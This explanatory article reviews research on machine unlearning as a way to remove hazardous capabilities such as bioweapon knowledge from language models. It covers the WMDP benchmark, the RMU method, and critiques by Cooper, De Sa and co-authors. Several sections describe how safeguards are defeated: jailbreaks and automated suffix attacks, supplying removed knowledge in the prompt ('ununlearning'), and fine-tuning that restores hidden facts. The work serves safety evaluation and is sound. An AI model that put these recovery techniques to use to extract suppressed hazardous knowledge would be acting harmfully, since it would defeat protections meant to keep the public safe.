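# Christopher De Sa and co-authors on machine unlearning as a way to remove dangerous capabilities from AI models

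## What is machine unlearning, and why did safety researchers turn to it?

Machine unlearning is a set of methods meant to undo the effect of chosen training data on an AI model, or to stop the model producing chosen content. Computer scientists first developed these methods to honour requests to delete personal data. Researchers have since proposed them for copyright disputes and for AI safety, where they hope to remove knowledge of, say, biological weapons from a model and leave everything else in place. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that the methods cannot deliver this, because nobody can cleanly define a dangerous capability as something to erase, and because a model can often reproduce what its developers tried to make it forget.

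The paper first appeared in December 2024. A revised version followed in October 2025 in the position-paper track of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Position papers argue for a view and need not report new experiments. The published version has 37 authors. A. Feder Cooper, whose profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center lists a post in computer science at Yale, led the project with Katherine Lee, who has since joined OpenAI. The project grew partly out of conversations around a workshop on generative AI and law. Most of the co-authors are machine-learning researchers, but some are legal scholars, including Pamela Samuelson and Mark Lemley.

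Christopher De Sa is one of the paper's 37 co-authors, who make its argument jointly. The AI Institutes' *People Directory Grid* lists him as an associate professor of computer science at Cornell University who works on high-performance machine learning, including training with low-precision arithmetic. The paper draws on three earlier works by De Sa and Cooper. The authors cite *Accuracy-Efficiency Trade-Offs and Accountability in Distributed ML Systems* (2021), written with Karen Levy, where they leave it to regulators to decide whether an efficient approximation of deletion is good enough. They cite *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022), written with Jonathan Frankle, on how hard it is to judge whether two models' outputs differ in a way that matters. *Coordinating Distributed Example Orders for Provably Accelerated Training* (2023) supports a related remark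 that the order in which examples reach a model affects its final state. Two training runs on identical data can therefore produce different models, so there is no single "model without the data" against which to check an altered one.

### From deletion requests to hazardous knowledge

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. During training, a program feeds the model a piece of text, measures how far its prediction is from the actual continuation, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Each sentence slightly changes many parameters, and because the program repeats this process an enormous number of times, each parameter is shaped by many sentences.

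An administrator can find and delete the database row that holds a phone number, but a model trained on text containing that number has no such row. Cooper and colleagues stress that deletion in the database sense has no direct counterpart for a model. Documents can be deleted from the training dataset, however, and the surest way to rid a model of a document's influence is to do that and train a new model on the rest. Researchers call this retraining from scratch and often describe it as the "gold standard" of unlearning. For a large model it means paying for the training run again, so most research has gone into substitutes.

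The term "machine unlearning" goes back to a 2015 paper by Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang, and interest in the idea grew because of privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a "right to be forgotten", which means they can have organisations erase their personal data in certain circumstances. Deleting the stored record may not be enough if a company has already trained a model on it. Some unlearning methods prepare for deletion in advance. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, for example, proposed splitting the training data into portions and training a separate model on each, so that the company has to retrain only the model whose portion contained the deleted record. Other methods alter the finished model and come with a proof that, under stated assumptions, the result is close to what retraining would have given. Neither approach has worked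 well for large generative models. The first cannot help with a model that was trained in the ordinary way, and both require a lot of computation at that scale.

Generative models also changed what people wanted from unlearning. Someone who asks for a home address to be removed from a chatbot's training data presumably also wants the chatbot to stop giving the address out. "Unlearning" came to cover two separate tasks, removal (ensuring that the data had no effect on the model's parameters) and suppression (making an output less likely).

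Safety researchers took up the second job on a larger scale. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that most earlier methods erased particular samples or facts. A few had broader targets, such as the concept of gender or the fictional world of Harry Potter, but nobody had shown that these methods could remove the scientific knowledge that helps people do harm. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues) still described privacy and data removal as the field's primary focus.

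Safety researchers turned to unlearning because the alternatives were weak. General-purpose models are dual-use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, and a US executive order of October 2023 had called for work on whether they could help people build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Developers' main safeguard was to train models to refuse harmful requests, but users kept finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around the refusal. Another option was data filtering, which removes hazardous documents before training, but Li and colleagues objected that an adversary could put the information back by fine-tuning the finished model, or training it further, on a small new dataset.

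Unlearning seemed to address both problems. A jailbreak can't extract knowledge that the model no longer has. And a company that keeps its model on its own servers can let a customer fine-tune it, then run unlearning on the result before anyone uses it. This second solution only works if the company can run unlearning after all fine-tuning is done, so it fails for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further.

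The idea reached policymakers quickly. An interim scientific report for the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 said that unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities", including those useful for making bioweapons and mounting cyberattacks. Cooper and colleagues cite this passage as a notable example of the claim they dispute.

### The WMDP test

Much of the optimism about unlearning in 2024 rested on a test and a method that Li and colleagues published together. The test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. It cost more than $200,000 to develop. Before it existed, AI companies and governments mostly tested for hazardous capabilities in private, so outside researchers had no common measure for judging whether an unlearning method worked.

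A public test of weapons knowledge could itself teach something dangerous, so the designers sorted knowledge into levels of hazard. The lowest level is ordinary textbook biology or computer security, which a model should keep. The highest level is actual instructions for a weapon, which the designers would not publish. WMDP's questions cover the level in between, which is knowledge that is a precursor to the highest level, closely related to it or part of it. The designers are betting that a model without this middle level will also lack most of the highest.

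Before writing the questions, academics and technical consultants set out how an attacker might proceed. The biology questions follow the path from planning an attack to building and testing a pathogen. The cybersecurity questions run from scouting a target to keeping control of a compromised machine. Well over half of them concern finding weaknesses and preparing an attack on them, which is often the hardest stage. The chemistry questions run from buying ingredients to deploying a weapon. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team dropped any that reviewers flagged as sensitive.

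Li and colleagues argued that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks knowledge that an attacker would need. They claimed less for high scores, because a model that does well may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. Critics have since questioned how much multiple-choice answers can show in either case.

The team made one check on the proxy, using 122 biology questions it had set aside during development as too sensitive to publish. A model's accuracy on this private set was close to its accuracy on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that accuracy on the middle band tracks knowledge of more hazardous facts, at least when the question format stays the same.

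### How RMU works

The method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), needs two collections of text: a forget set, whose effect it tries to undo, and a retain set, on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. For biology, the forget set was the research papers from which the team had written the WMDP questions. For cybersecurity, it was passages from the code-sharing site GitHub that another language model had rated as detailed material on offensive hacking. The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. RMU never trains on the test questions, but in biology it does train on their sources, so the biology test is weaker evidence of how far the forgetting spreads beyond the texts supplied.

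Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts a model according to its output, whereas RMU targets the model's internal processing. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to compute their results. RMU disrupts the activations at one fairly early layer whenever the text resembles the forget set.

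It starts with two copies of the model, one frozen and one that training will update. Write $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ and $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ for their activations at the chosen layer on token $t$. The method draws a random vector $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1 at the start and keeps it fixed throughout. The forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert_2^2\right]$$

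Here $x_f$ is a text from the forget set, $L_f$ is its number of tokens, and $c$ is a constant that sets how far the activations must move. The loss is the average squared distance between the activations on hazardous text and the target $c\,\mathbf{u}$. Reducing it drags all hazardous text, whatever its content, towards the same arbitrary point. The retain loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

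which measures how far the activations on harmless text have drifted from those of the original model. RMU minimises the weighted sum

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

At the first step the two copies are identical, so the retain loss is zero and only the forget loss drives the change. Once performance on harmless text starts to degrade, the retain loss counteracts the damage, and its weight $\alpha$ is large. For Zephyr-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, the team set $\alpha$ to 1,200 and $c$ to 6.5. The procedure needs little compute because it updates only the chosen layer and the two before it.

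RMU's use of a random direction grew out of an earlier method called CUT. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, had announced CUT in a post also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, along with an earlier release of 4,157 questions. CUT pushed activations on hazardous text in a direction that was supposed to represent a novice's understanding. When Li and colleagues analyzed the method, they found that the direction hardly mattered. CUT worked because it made the activations unusually large, which later layers could not process, and a random direction did just as well. RMU therefore disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text rather than replacing expert knowledge with a beginner's.

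### The original results

The team measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. The scores for Zephyr-7B, in per cent correct, set RMU beside three older unlearning methods:

| | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 |
| SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 |
| SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 |
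| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| Random guessing | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Random guessing gets 25% of the answers right, so the margin above 25% is the fairer measure. That margin fell from 38.7 points to 6.2 in biology and from 19.0 to 3.2 in cybersecurity, while the MMLU score fell by one point. The older methods removed less knowledge and damaged the model more. Results were similar for two larger models, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they doubted that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability. Zephyr-7B's chemistry score stayed at 45.8%.

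But the MMLU average hides larger losses in some subjects. The model's score dropped only from 68.1% to 63.2% on college biology, but it fell from 65.0% to 45.0% on computer security and from 52.4% to 25.9% on virology, about what random guessing would score. Students and defenders need this introductory material. Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU "unlearns too much" and suggested that a company could serve the unlearned model to the public and keep the original for vetted users such as virologists and security professionals.

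They also tested whether the model still held the knowledge internally. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the right answer off a model's internal activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. An automated attack that searches for a string of characters to append to a prompt jailbroke the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps. The RMU version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing, but this evidence is limited because the team tried only one prompt from each subject. They conceded that a method which alters only three layers perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", and they found that further training on the cybersecurity forget set restored the lost score.

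RMU is now an old method, and it was tested on models that are small by current standards, but researchers still compare new work with it. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) introduces a method called UUE and applies it to Zephyr-7B, using WMDP's forget texts and, again, Wikitext as the retain set. UUE's WMDP scores are both lower than RMU's, and its MMLU score is slightly higher.

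## Why do the authors say that erasing a dangerous capability is ill-defined?

Cooper and colleagues think that there is usually no definite thing to erase when a developer wants to remove a dangerous capability. A developer can find a document in a training dataset and delete it, but no standard procedure turns "the ability to help someone make a weapon" into a list of documents to delete. Researchers assume that there is a definite thing to erase when they rank methods such as RMU and UUE by how far each one lowers a WMDP score and how little else it damages. Cooper and colleagues call the gaps between what unlearning methods do and what policymakers want from them "mismatches", and their safety argument mostly applies these mismatches to weapons knowledge.

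### Removal and suppression

De Sa and co-authors use "removal" to mean taking specific data, such as a particular paper on designing new flu viruses, out of the training set and retraining the model from scratch. This guarantees that the paper has no influence at all on the new model, but the guarantee covers only that paper.

Suppression starts with a model that has already learned from the unwanted data. Some methods change the model, through further training or by editing chosen parameters, so that certain outputs become less likely. Others leave the model unchanged and modify the system around it. For example, a filter can block a question about the structure of the smallpox virus before it reaches the model, or block the answer before it reaches the user. These filters are often machine-learning models themselves, and they make mistakes. Cooper and colleagues doubt that any of these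 methods should be called "unlearning". They think the methods more closely resemble alignment techniques, the further training that developers use to make a model behave as they want.

The paper's main text discusses WMDP but does not name RMU. By the paper's definitions, though, RMU is a form of suppression, because it alters a model that has already learned from the unwanted data. Li and colleagues describe their aim as "directly removing hazardous knowledge", and they took the failure of their linear probes as a sign that RMU does more than hide that knowledge. They judge removal by whether anyone can still get the knowledge out of the model, whereas Cooper and colleagues judge it by whether the data ever shaped the model's parameters.

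The lack of strict removal is not by itself a serious objection on safety grounds, because someone worried about weapons mostly cares what the model will tell people. It matters more legally, since suppression would not satisfy a law that required a company to delete a training example. The authors also make an exception for illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, which may need to be removed whatever the model produces. The safety problem is that suppressed knowledge may still be in the model and appear in its outputs, so a developer who treats suppression as deletion will underestimate the remaining risk.

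### What retraining from scratch can reach

The first version of the paper defines three targets for unlearning, and the revised version moves these definitions to an appendix. One target is observed information, which is data that the model was explicitly shown during training. The authors give the example of a sentence containing Susan's phone number. The target can be that sentence, the number alone or every text that mentions Susan.

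Latent information is data that the model never saw, but that someone can derive or elicit from the patterns it learned. For example, if one text says that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday and another says that Susan lives in Philadelphia, a model may produce the statement that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, although no document contains it. The statement could also be false, since Carlos might join by video call.

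Higher-order concepts are combinations of observed and latent information that appear in the model as coherent abstractions, knowledge, capabilities or skills. The authors' examples include basketball, Spiderman, justice, gravity and mathematical reasoning. A dangerous capability, such as knowing how to synthesise a toxic molecule, is also a higher-order concept. The authors admit that this definition is "somewhat arbitrary", because latent information ranges from simple deductions to elaborate skills, and they do not try to say where a deduction becomes a concept. Their argument doesn't depend on that distinction, because both deductions and skills emerge during training and neither is an entry in the dataset that a developer could delete.

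To retrain a model from scratch, a developer needs a list of data to leave out, so retraining acts directly only on observed information. Leaving data out can still affect a capability, since a model with less to learn from may be less able, but in general nobody knows exactly which documents contribute to a given inference or skill. For this reason, Cooper and colleagues use quotation marks when they describe retraining as the "gold standard."

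De Sa and co-authors give the example of a company that wants to remove Spiderman from an image generator. The company could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman that it finds and train a new model, but the new model might still produce a recognisable Spiderman from other images, including any remaining pictures of people in Spiderman costumes. The company could also delete everything related to comic books, spiders, human figures and the colours red and blue. That would probably be more effective, but it would also destroy much of the model's usefulness. The instruction "remove Spiderman" does not specify where to stop between these extremes.

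This also makes unlearning methods harder to evaluate. Researchers sometimes judge a method that takes less compute than retraining by comparing its results with those of a model retrained from scratch. It is fairly clear which data to leave out of the retraining when the target is a phone number, but when the target is a capability, someone must first choose the documents, and different choices produce different retrained models. The same unlearning method could look successful compared with one of these models and poor compared with another.

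### Where does hazardous knowledge begin?

Some safety targets are well defined. The authors mention non-consensual intimate images, which are harmful in themselves, and the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, which has a high potential for harmful use. They point out that nobody can make a molecule from its formula alone, but the formula of a sufficiently dangerous one may already be a risk. A developer can search for such items and delete them.

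Cooper and colleagues argue that topics such as synthetic biology and chemistry, which some proponents of unlearning treat as removable, are too broad and loosely specified to be targets for removal. They add that these topics connect to all sorts of other information in the training data. Their main example is a high-school chemistry curriculum, whose lessons are innocuous but together contain enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules. A developer who deletes only hazardous documents would leave this curriculum in place, and deleting it as well would mean losing a basic school subject. Cooper and colleagues make this argument in principle and do not test how readily a model would derive the formulas.

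Li and colleagues faced the same problem when they wrote WMDP, and they used their judgement to solve it. They counted viral vector engineering as hazardous, despite its significant benefits for gene therapy, because they thought wide public access to this knowledge had little value and could do harm. They mostly left out defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, so that unlearning would not remove it. These decisions are sensible, but another panel of experts could reasonably have made different ones.

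Their choice of retain set more strongly suggests that the boundary problem is practical and not just a matter of wording. They had collected harmless texts on biology and cybersecurity to help an unlearning method keep the legitimate parts of each subject. RMU worked better without them, apparently because training on text so close to the forget set retaught the model some of the unwanted knowledge. The team used general Wikipedia articles instead, and acknowledged that RMU therefore "cannot determine exactly what knowledge to unlearn and retain". This helps explain why the model's virology score fell to about chance. The difficulty of separating harmless from hazardous material may be partly a weakness of RMU, and the team published the unused texts in the hope that later methods could use them.

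Cooper and colleagues give a general reason to expect such side effects. Developers can't reliably trace which parameters produce which outputs, so a change aimed at one topic may also affect others. LLMU, one of the older methods that Li and colleagues tested, barely lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score but cut its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, from 7.33 to 1.00. With RMU, the MT-Bench score was 7.10.

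### Danger depends on the user

Even with a perfect boundary around hazardous information, erasing a dangerous capability would still be ill-defined, because the same output can be harmless when given to one person and dangerous when given to another. For example, a developer might want a model to unlearn "how to synthesize a toxic molecule", but whether someone can make the molecule depends partly on what they already know. A user might have a recipe from another source and need the model only to explain the difficult parts. Or the user might lack a single "missing piece", such as the details of one chemical reaction, which a developer would have little reason to erase because it is innocuous on its own.

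Companies already assess a model's risk partly by who is using it. Cooper and colleagues quote a passage from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, in which a model counts as high risk if it enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or if it gives someone with basic training enough help to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear one.

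The user might have found the missing piece with a search engine, an objection the authors acknowledge but set aside because they take no position on whether existing models pose a significant risk. The objection still matters, because a fact that is easy to find adds little danger when a model knows it, and a developer can put a fact in the forget set if it is hard to find and useful mainly for weapons. The example is most convincing for facts that are ordinary in legitimate chemistry but that this user could not have found or recognised without help. Unlearning is a poor tool for such facts because erasing them would harm many honest users.

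The authors' other example is a model that suggests formulas for new drugs. Such a model is arguably meant to lower the expertise that drug discovery requires. It can't establish whether a molecule it proposes is safe for people to take, because that requires laboratory experiments and human trials. Since nobody yet knows whether the output is beneficial or harmful, a developer can't list the harmful outputs in advance. This differs from the missing-piece case, where the danger comes from what the user knows.

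Taken strictly, the dual-use argument shows that no change to a model can guarantee that people will never misuse its outputs. The same is true of output filters, refusals and chemistry textbooks, so the argument gives no special reason to reject unlearning. Li and colleagues did not promise such a guarantee. They described unlearning as "one piece of a larger sociotechnical solution" and warned that erasing dual-use knowledge could hurt defenders as much as attackers. The argument does count against stronger claims, such as the suggestion that unlearning can remove a model's capability to help with bioweapons.

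### What a multiple-choice score can show

Developers who rely on measurements instead of a definition usually test for hazardous knowledge with WMDP, which Cooper and colleagues criticise in a footnote. They doubt that multiple-choice questions are the best way to measure these risks. They add that the format leaves no room for open-ended reasoning, such as when a user puts the relevant facts into the prompt and asks the model to work from them. The first version of the paper also explains that researchers accept this limitation because free-form answers are very hard to score reliably.

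The test that Li and colleagues used is narrow because the model did not have to write an answer. The software compared the scores that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token, and took the highest as its choice. The team tested harmless ability in open conversation, with MT-Bench, but the only comparable check for hazardous knowledge was an attempt to jailbreak the model on two prompts.

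So a low WMDP score is evidence, but weaker evidence than it looks. A model that can't pick the right fact out of four when asked directly probably won't supply that fact in ordinary use. The score is a much poorer guide to what a determined user who already has some of the knowledge could get from the model.

### Does a vague boundary make a target useless?

Many useful categories have vague edges. Nobody can say exactly where medicine ends and biology begins, but people sort books into the two without much trouble. A developer could likewise choose a forget set, accept some errors at the edge and measure the result. Cooper and colleagues concede that unlearning can perhaps limit the information in a model or suppress its outputs, making certain unsafe outputs less likely. The practical question is how much a developer can achieve with an imperfect boundary, and how much neighbouring knowledge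 the model would lose.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, provide the best evidence that a developer can achieve a lot by filtering training data. They tried to keep language models from learning medicine while preserving related subjects such as biology. Medicine stood in for a dangerous capability because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show real ones. They used a classifier to label the medical tokens in a large collection of educational web pages, then trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch. In one version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder, which counts as removal in Cooper and colleagues' sense, applied to the higher-order concept of medicine.

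They filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents because a short medical passage may sit in an otherwise unrelated text, and a model can learn from such fragments. They give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. This supports the worry that a narrow forget set misses relevant material, but it also suggests filtering smaller units of text as a remedy.

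The experiment turns the boundary problem into two quantities. Recall, $R$, is the share of all medical tokens that the filter catches, and precision, $P$, is the share of the tokens it catches that really are medical. A filter with low recall is too narrow, and one with low precision is too wide. For their main results, Rathi and Radford chose the setting with the highest value of

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

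which is high only if both quantities are high. They also varied the setting so that the filter discarded anywhere from 3% to 50% of all tokens. At any given level of damage to medical knowledge, filtering tokens did less harm to biology than filtering documents.

The biggest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Models trained on filtered data scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology, other sciences or non-scientific subjects. Rathi and Radford also had the models write answers to common health questions, which partly addresses the objection to multiple choice. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated the token-filtered models' answers ten times less correct than the unfiltered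 model's.

These results count against a strong reading of Cooper and colleagues, that a capability without clear boundaries can't be a useful target for removal. They had written that the relation between deleting data and losing a concept is not well understood. Here, deleting the data had a large and fairly selective effect, even though the classifier made errors.

But the test was easier than the safety problem in two ways. Before measuring how well the models predicted medical and biological text, Rathi and Radford used Claude Sonnet 4 to take non-medical documents out of the medical collection and medical ones out of the others. That made the comparison cleaner but removed many of the borderline cases that the boundary argument is about. More importantly, they removed a whole field, and few developers would want a general-purpose model that knows no medicine. A safety team would have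 to remove the dangerous part of virology and leave the rest for students and doctors. Nobody has shown that a filter can separate the dangerous part from the rest as well as it separates medicine from biology.

Better methods can reduce the harm done by an imperfect boundary. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests a method called SGTM, which is meant to confine unwanted knowledge to one part of a model during training so that a developer can delete that part afterwards. One experiment aimed to remove knowledge of Wikipedia's material on the military and warfare while preserving the related subjects of history, biography and transportation. SGTM produced more forgetting than either a weak or a strict data filter at any given level of performance on the retained material. It also made training less efficient, so the final model did somewhat worse on that material. Even with this method, a developer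 has to decide how much knowledge of history to give up to remove more knowledge of war.

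## How can a model produce again what it was made to forget?

A model may still be able to produce material that its developer chose to erase. It can infer the material from other information it retains, or a user can supply it in the prompt. Cooper and colleagues discuss both possibilities, which apply even to a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted documents. Further training can also bring unlearned information back. Cooper and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, but other researchers have measured it far more thoroughly.

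### Inference from what remains

The Spiderman example from Cooper and colleagues shows how a model might still produce something after its developers delete the obvious data. In its simplest form, the argument is that if facts A and B together imply fact C, a model that knows A and B and can reason can work out C, even if a developer has made it forget C. In the earlier example, A is Carlos's planned visit, B is Susan's address, and C is where Carlos will be on Thursday.

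A developer who wants to remove C has three options. One is to erase A or B as well, but then the model loses a fact the developer wanted to keep and everything else that depends on it. That loss is small if the fact is Susan's address, but much larger if it is part of a high-school chemistry course.

Disabling the model's ability to reason would also prevent the inference, but a model that can't combine two facts is useless for most purposes.

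The remaining option is to train the model to reason normally except when it would combine A and B to get C. This is closest to what developers want but probably hard, because neural networks tend to learn simple general rules more easily than narrow exceptions. The exception may be so shallow that it fails when someone rewords the question, or so broad that the model reasons worse about other things.

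The argument only covers information that can be deduced from other things the model knows. Nobody can deduce a random phone number from ordinary facts about its owner, and a group of facts with few links to anything else can be erased together with little loss of other knowledge. Dangerous knowledge probably includes both experimental results that nobody could deduce and conclusions that a trained chemist would reach unaided, and the argument is much stronger for the conclusions.

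It also leaves open whether real models make such inferences. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this with harmless facts. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on statements about Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, replacing each city's name with a code such as "City 50337". Each statement gave the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a known one. To rule out easy shortcuts, the team used known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added random errors of up to 200 kilometres to the distances. No single statement revealed which city a code stood for, but together they fixed its position.

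The team trained ten models, each on 25,225 examples, and then asked them kinds of questions that were not in the training data. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. When asked which city a code stood for, they gave the right name 56% of the time on average. On multiple-choice questions about common foods in each city, with five options, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57% when the wrong options were foods from nearby countries. These questions take two steps, because the model has to identify the country before it can pick the food.

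Other tasks gave similar but less reliable results. Models trained only on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could often write down its definition if it was simple, such as $x + 14$, but they struggled with more complicated functions. When the data came from a mixture of two functions, the models beat the baseline but still did poorly. In the city task, the models answered Istanbul when the hidden city was Ankara, even if the team gave them distances to nearby Turkish cities, so the team chose five famous cities.

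Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to do this in situations that matter for safety, which would require much more complex inferences. The experiment's task was also easier than rebuilding deleted knowledge, since the models already knew a lot about Paris and only had to connect a code to it. But GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and GPT-4 did better on all four tasks where the team compared the two. Current models can also write out long chains of reasoning, which the experiment did not allow. The failures are therefore weak evidence about what a current model could infer.

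### Information in the prompt

The third mismatch Cooper and colleagues describe is that "models are not equivalent to their outputs". Researchers usually judge unlearning by a model's answers, but an answer depends on the prompt as well as the model. Cooper and colleagues imagine a company that retrains a model without one person's records but keeps the records of similar people. If a user then types in that person's address and demographic details and asks about their health, the model can combine these details with the patterns it learned from the similar people and reveal something sensitive. They note that even a wrong guess may violate the person's privacy.

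De Sa and his co-authors apply the same reasoning to safety. If a user puts unlearned information into the prompt, the model can reason about it again and might produce the same output as it would have without unlearning.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* relates this to "ununlearning", a term from *UnUnlearning* by Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024). Ununlearning means using the prompt to give a model knowledge that it has lost or never had. Five of the nine people who wrote *UnUnlearning* also co-wrote the other paper, so the two are not independent support for the idea.

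Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a model that defines a cat as something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger as a big striped cat, and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. Even if a developer makes the model forget tigers perfectly, a user can explain in the prompt that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model can then answer questions about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would have to erase "big" or "striped" too, which would damage what the model knows about zebras.

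In their notation, $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ is the unlearned one and $\hat{X}$ is the forbidden material. Ununlearning succeeds when

$$\hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X}) \approx M(\hat{X})$$

that is, when a suitable prompt makes the unlearned model respond to the forbidden material much as the original did. No unlearning method can do better than a model that never saw any tiger data, and even that model can learn about tigers from the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and answers, though they expect those filters to have limits of their own.

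Shumailov and colleagues argue from examples and don't measure how well ununlearning works. The obvious objection is that someone has to supply the missing information. A user who can explain what a tiger is must already know, so the model has only helped with the reasoning. Unlearning could therefore still hinder a novice who doesn't know what to supply, even if it does little to stop an expert. This protection is weaker if the model is connected to a search engine, because it might find the missing facts without the user's help. Shumailov and colleagues count anything a model can retrieve as knowledge available to it.

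The city experiment suggests that putting information in the prompt isn't always enough for a model to use it. Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of their training examples into GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training the model on them, and it did no better than the baseline on questions about the hidden cities. But working out a location from a list of distances, without written reasoning, is much harder than using a one-line definition of a tiger.

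### Does unlearning take facts out of the parameters?

Cooper and colleagues cite research in which a model regained unlearned capabilities through further training, and they add that it is unclear which training data contribute to such capabilities. This recovery, called relearning, matters because it may show whether unlearning removed knowledge or only hid it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise definition of the difference. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has really removed this fact, the model's parameters should look no different from how they would have looked if the true date had been 1949. Formally, let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\theta$ the parameters after the original training and $U$ the unlearning method. The method has fully removed the fact if and only if

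$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. They collected facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then trained the model on 628 of them and tested it on another 157. Learning the date of one event shouldn't help the model date an unrelated one. If accuracy on the 157 facts rises anyway, the model probably still had them, and unlearning had only made it less likely to give them.

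They mainly used Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, and three unlearning methods. One was RMU. Another, gradient difference, trains the model to predict the forget set worse while maintaining its predictions on the retain set. The third trains the model on wrong answers. For the main results, Deeb and Roger limited each method's strength so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. They measured the outcome as

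$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

with both accuracies taken on the 157 held-out facts.

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. More aggressive unlearning didn't prevent recovery. In one test on the dates of events, RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on material the model should have kept fell to 25%, but the model still recovered most of the forgotten dates.

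Two of the three unlearning methods worked better on facts the model had learned more recently. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years, fine-tuned the model on them and then applied unlearning. RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the other two methods' rates were below 35%. Since guessing among four options gives 25%, those models had little usable knowledge left of the birth years. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. They had only one dataset of this kind, but the result suggests that researchers who test unlearning on newly taught facts may overestimate how well it works.

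They also checked whether the retraining itself was teaching the answers. They took a model that had never seen the birthdays and trained it on some of them. Its best accuracy on the rest was 31.2%, only a little above guessing, so RMU's high recovery rate on the birthdays is good evidence that RMU hid them. They also deliberately built a model that still contained the birthdays but mostly failed to give them, with an accuracy of 35%. Retraining raised this to 83%, so the test can detect hidden knowledge.

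Several teams have reported similar recovery of hazardous knowledge in unlearned models with seven or eight billion parameters.

The test has two limits. A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the facts are gone, because a method might hide each one in a different part of the model. The test also needs independent facts, and capabilities don't divide into independent parts. Deeb and Roger give the example of coding, where practising some tasks helps with others. Their results are strong evidence that common methods leave facts in a model's parameters, but they don't directly measure whether a dangerous skill survives.

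### Do relearning tests re-teach the answers?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some other relearning tests teach the model the information they are supposed to detect. They turned TOFU, a popular unlearning dataset about 200 fictitious writers, into 2,000 multiple-choice questions. They then fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before the dataset existed, on up to 500 of these questions. Its accuracy on the held-out questions improved significantly, although it had never learned about the fictitious writers and so had nothing to recover. The questions apparently share patterns that help a model guess the right answer.

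A researcher who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model might wrongly conclude that the model had recovered the forgotten knowledge. Feng and colleagues raise a similar doubt about tests that automatically search for a prompt to make the model answer correctly, since the prompt itself may contain information about the answers.

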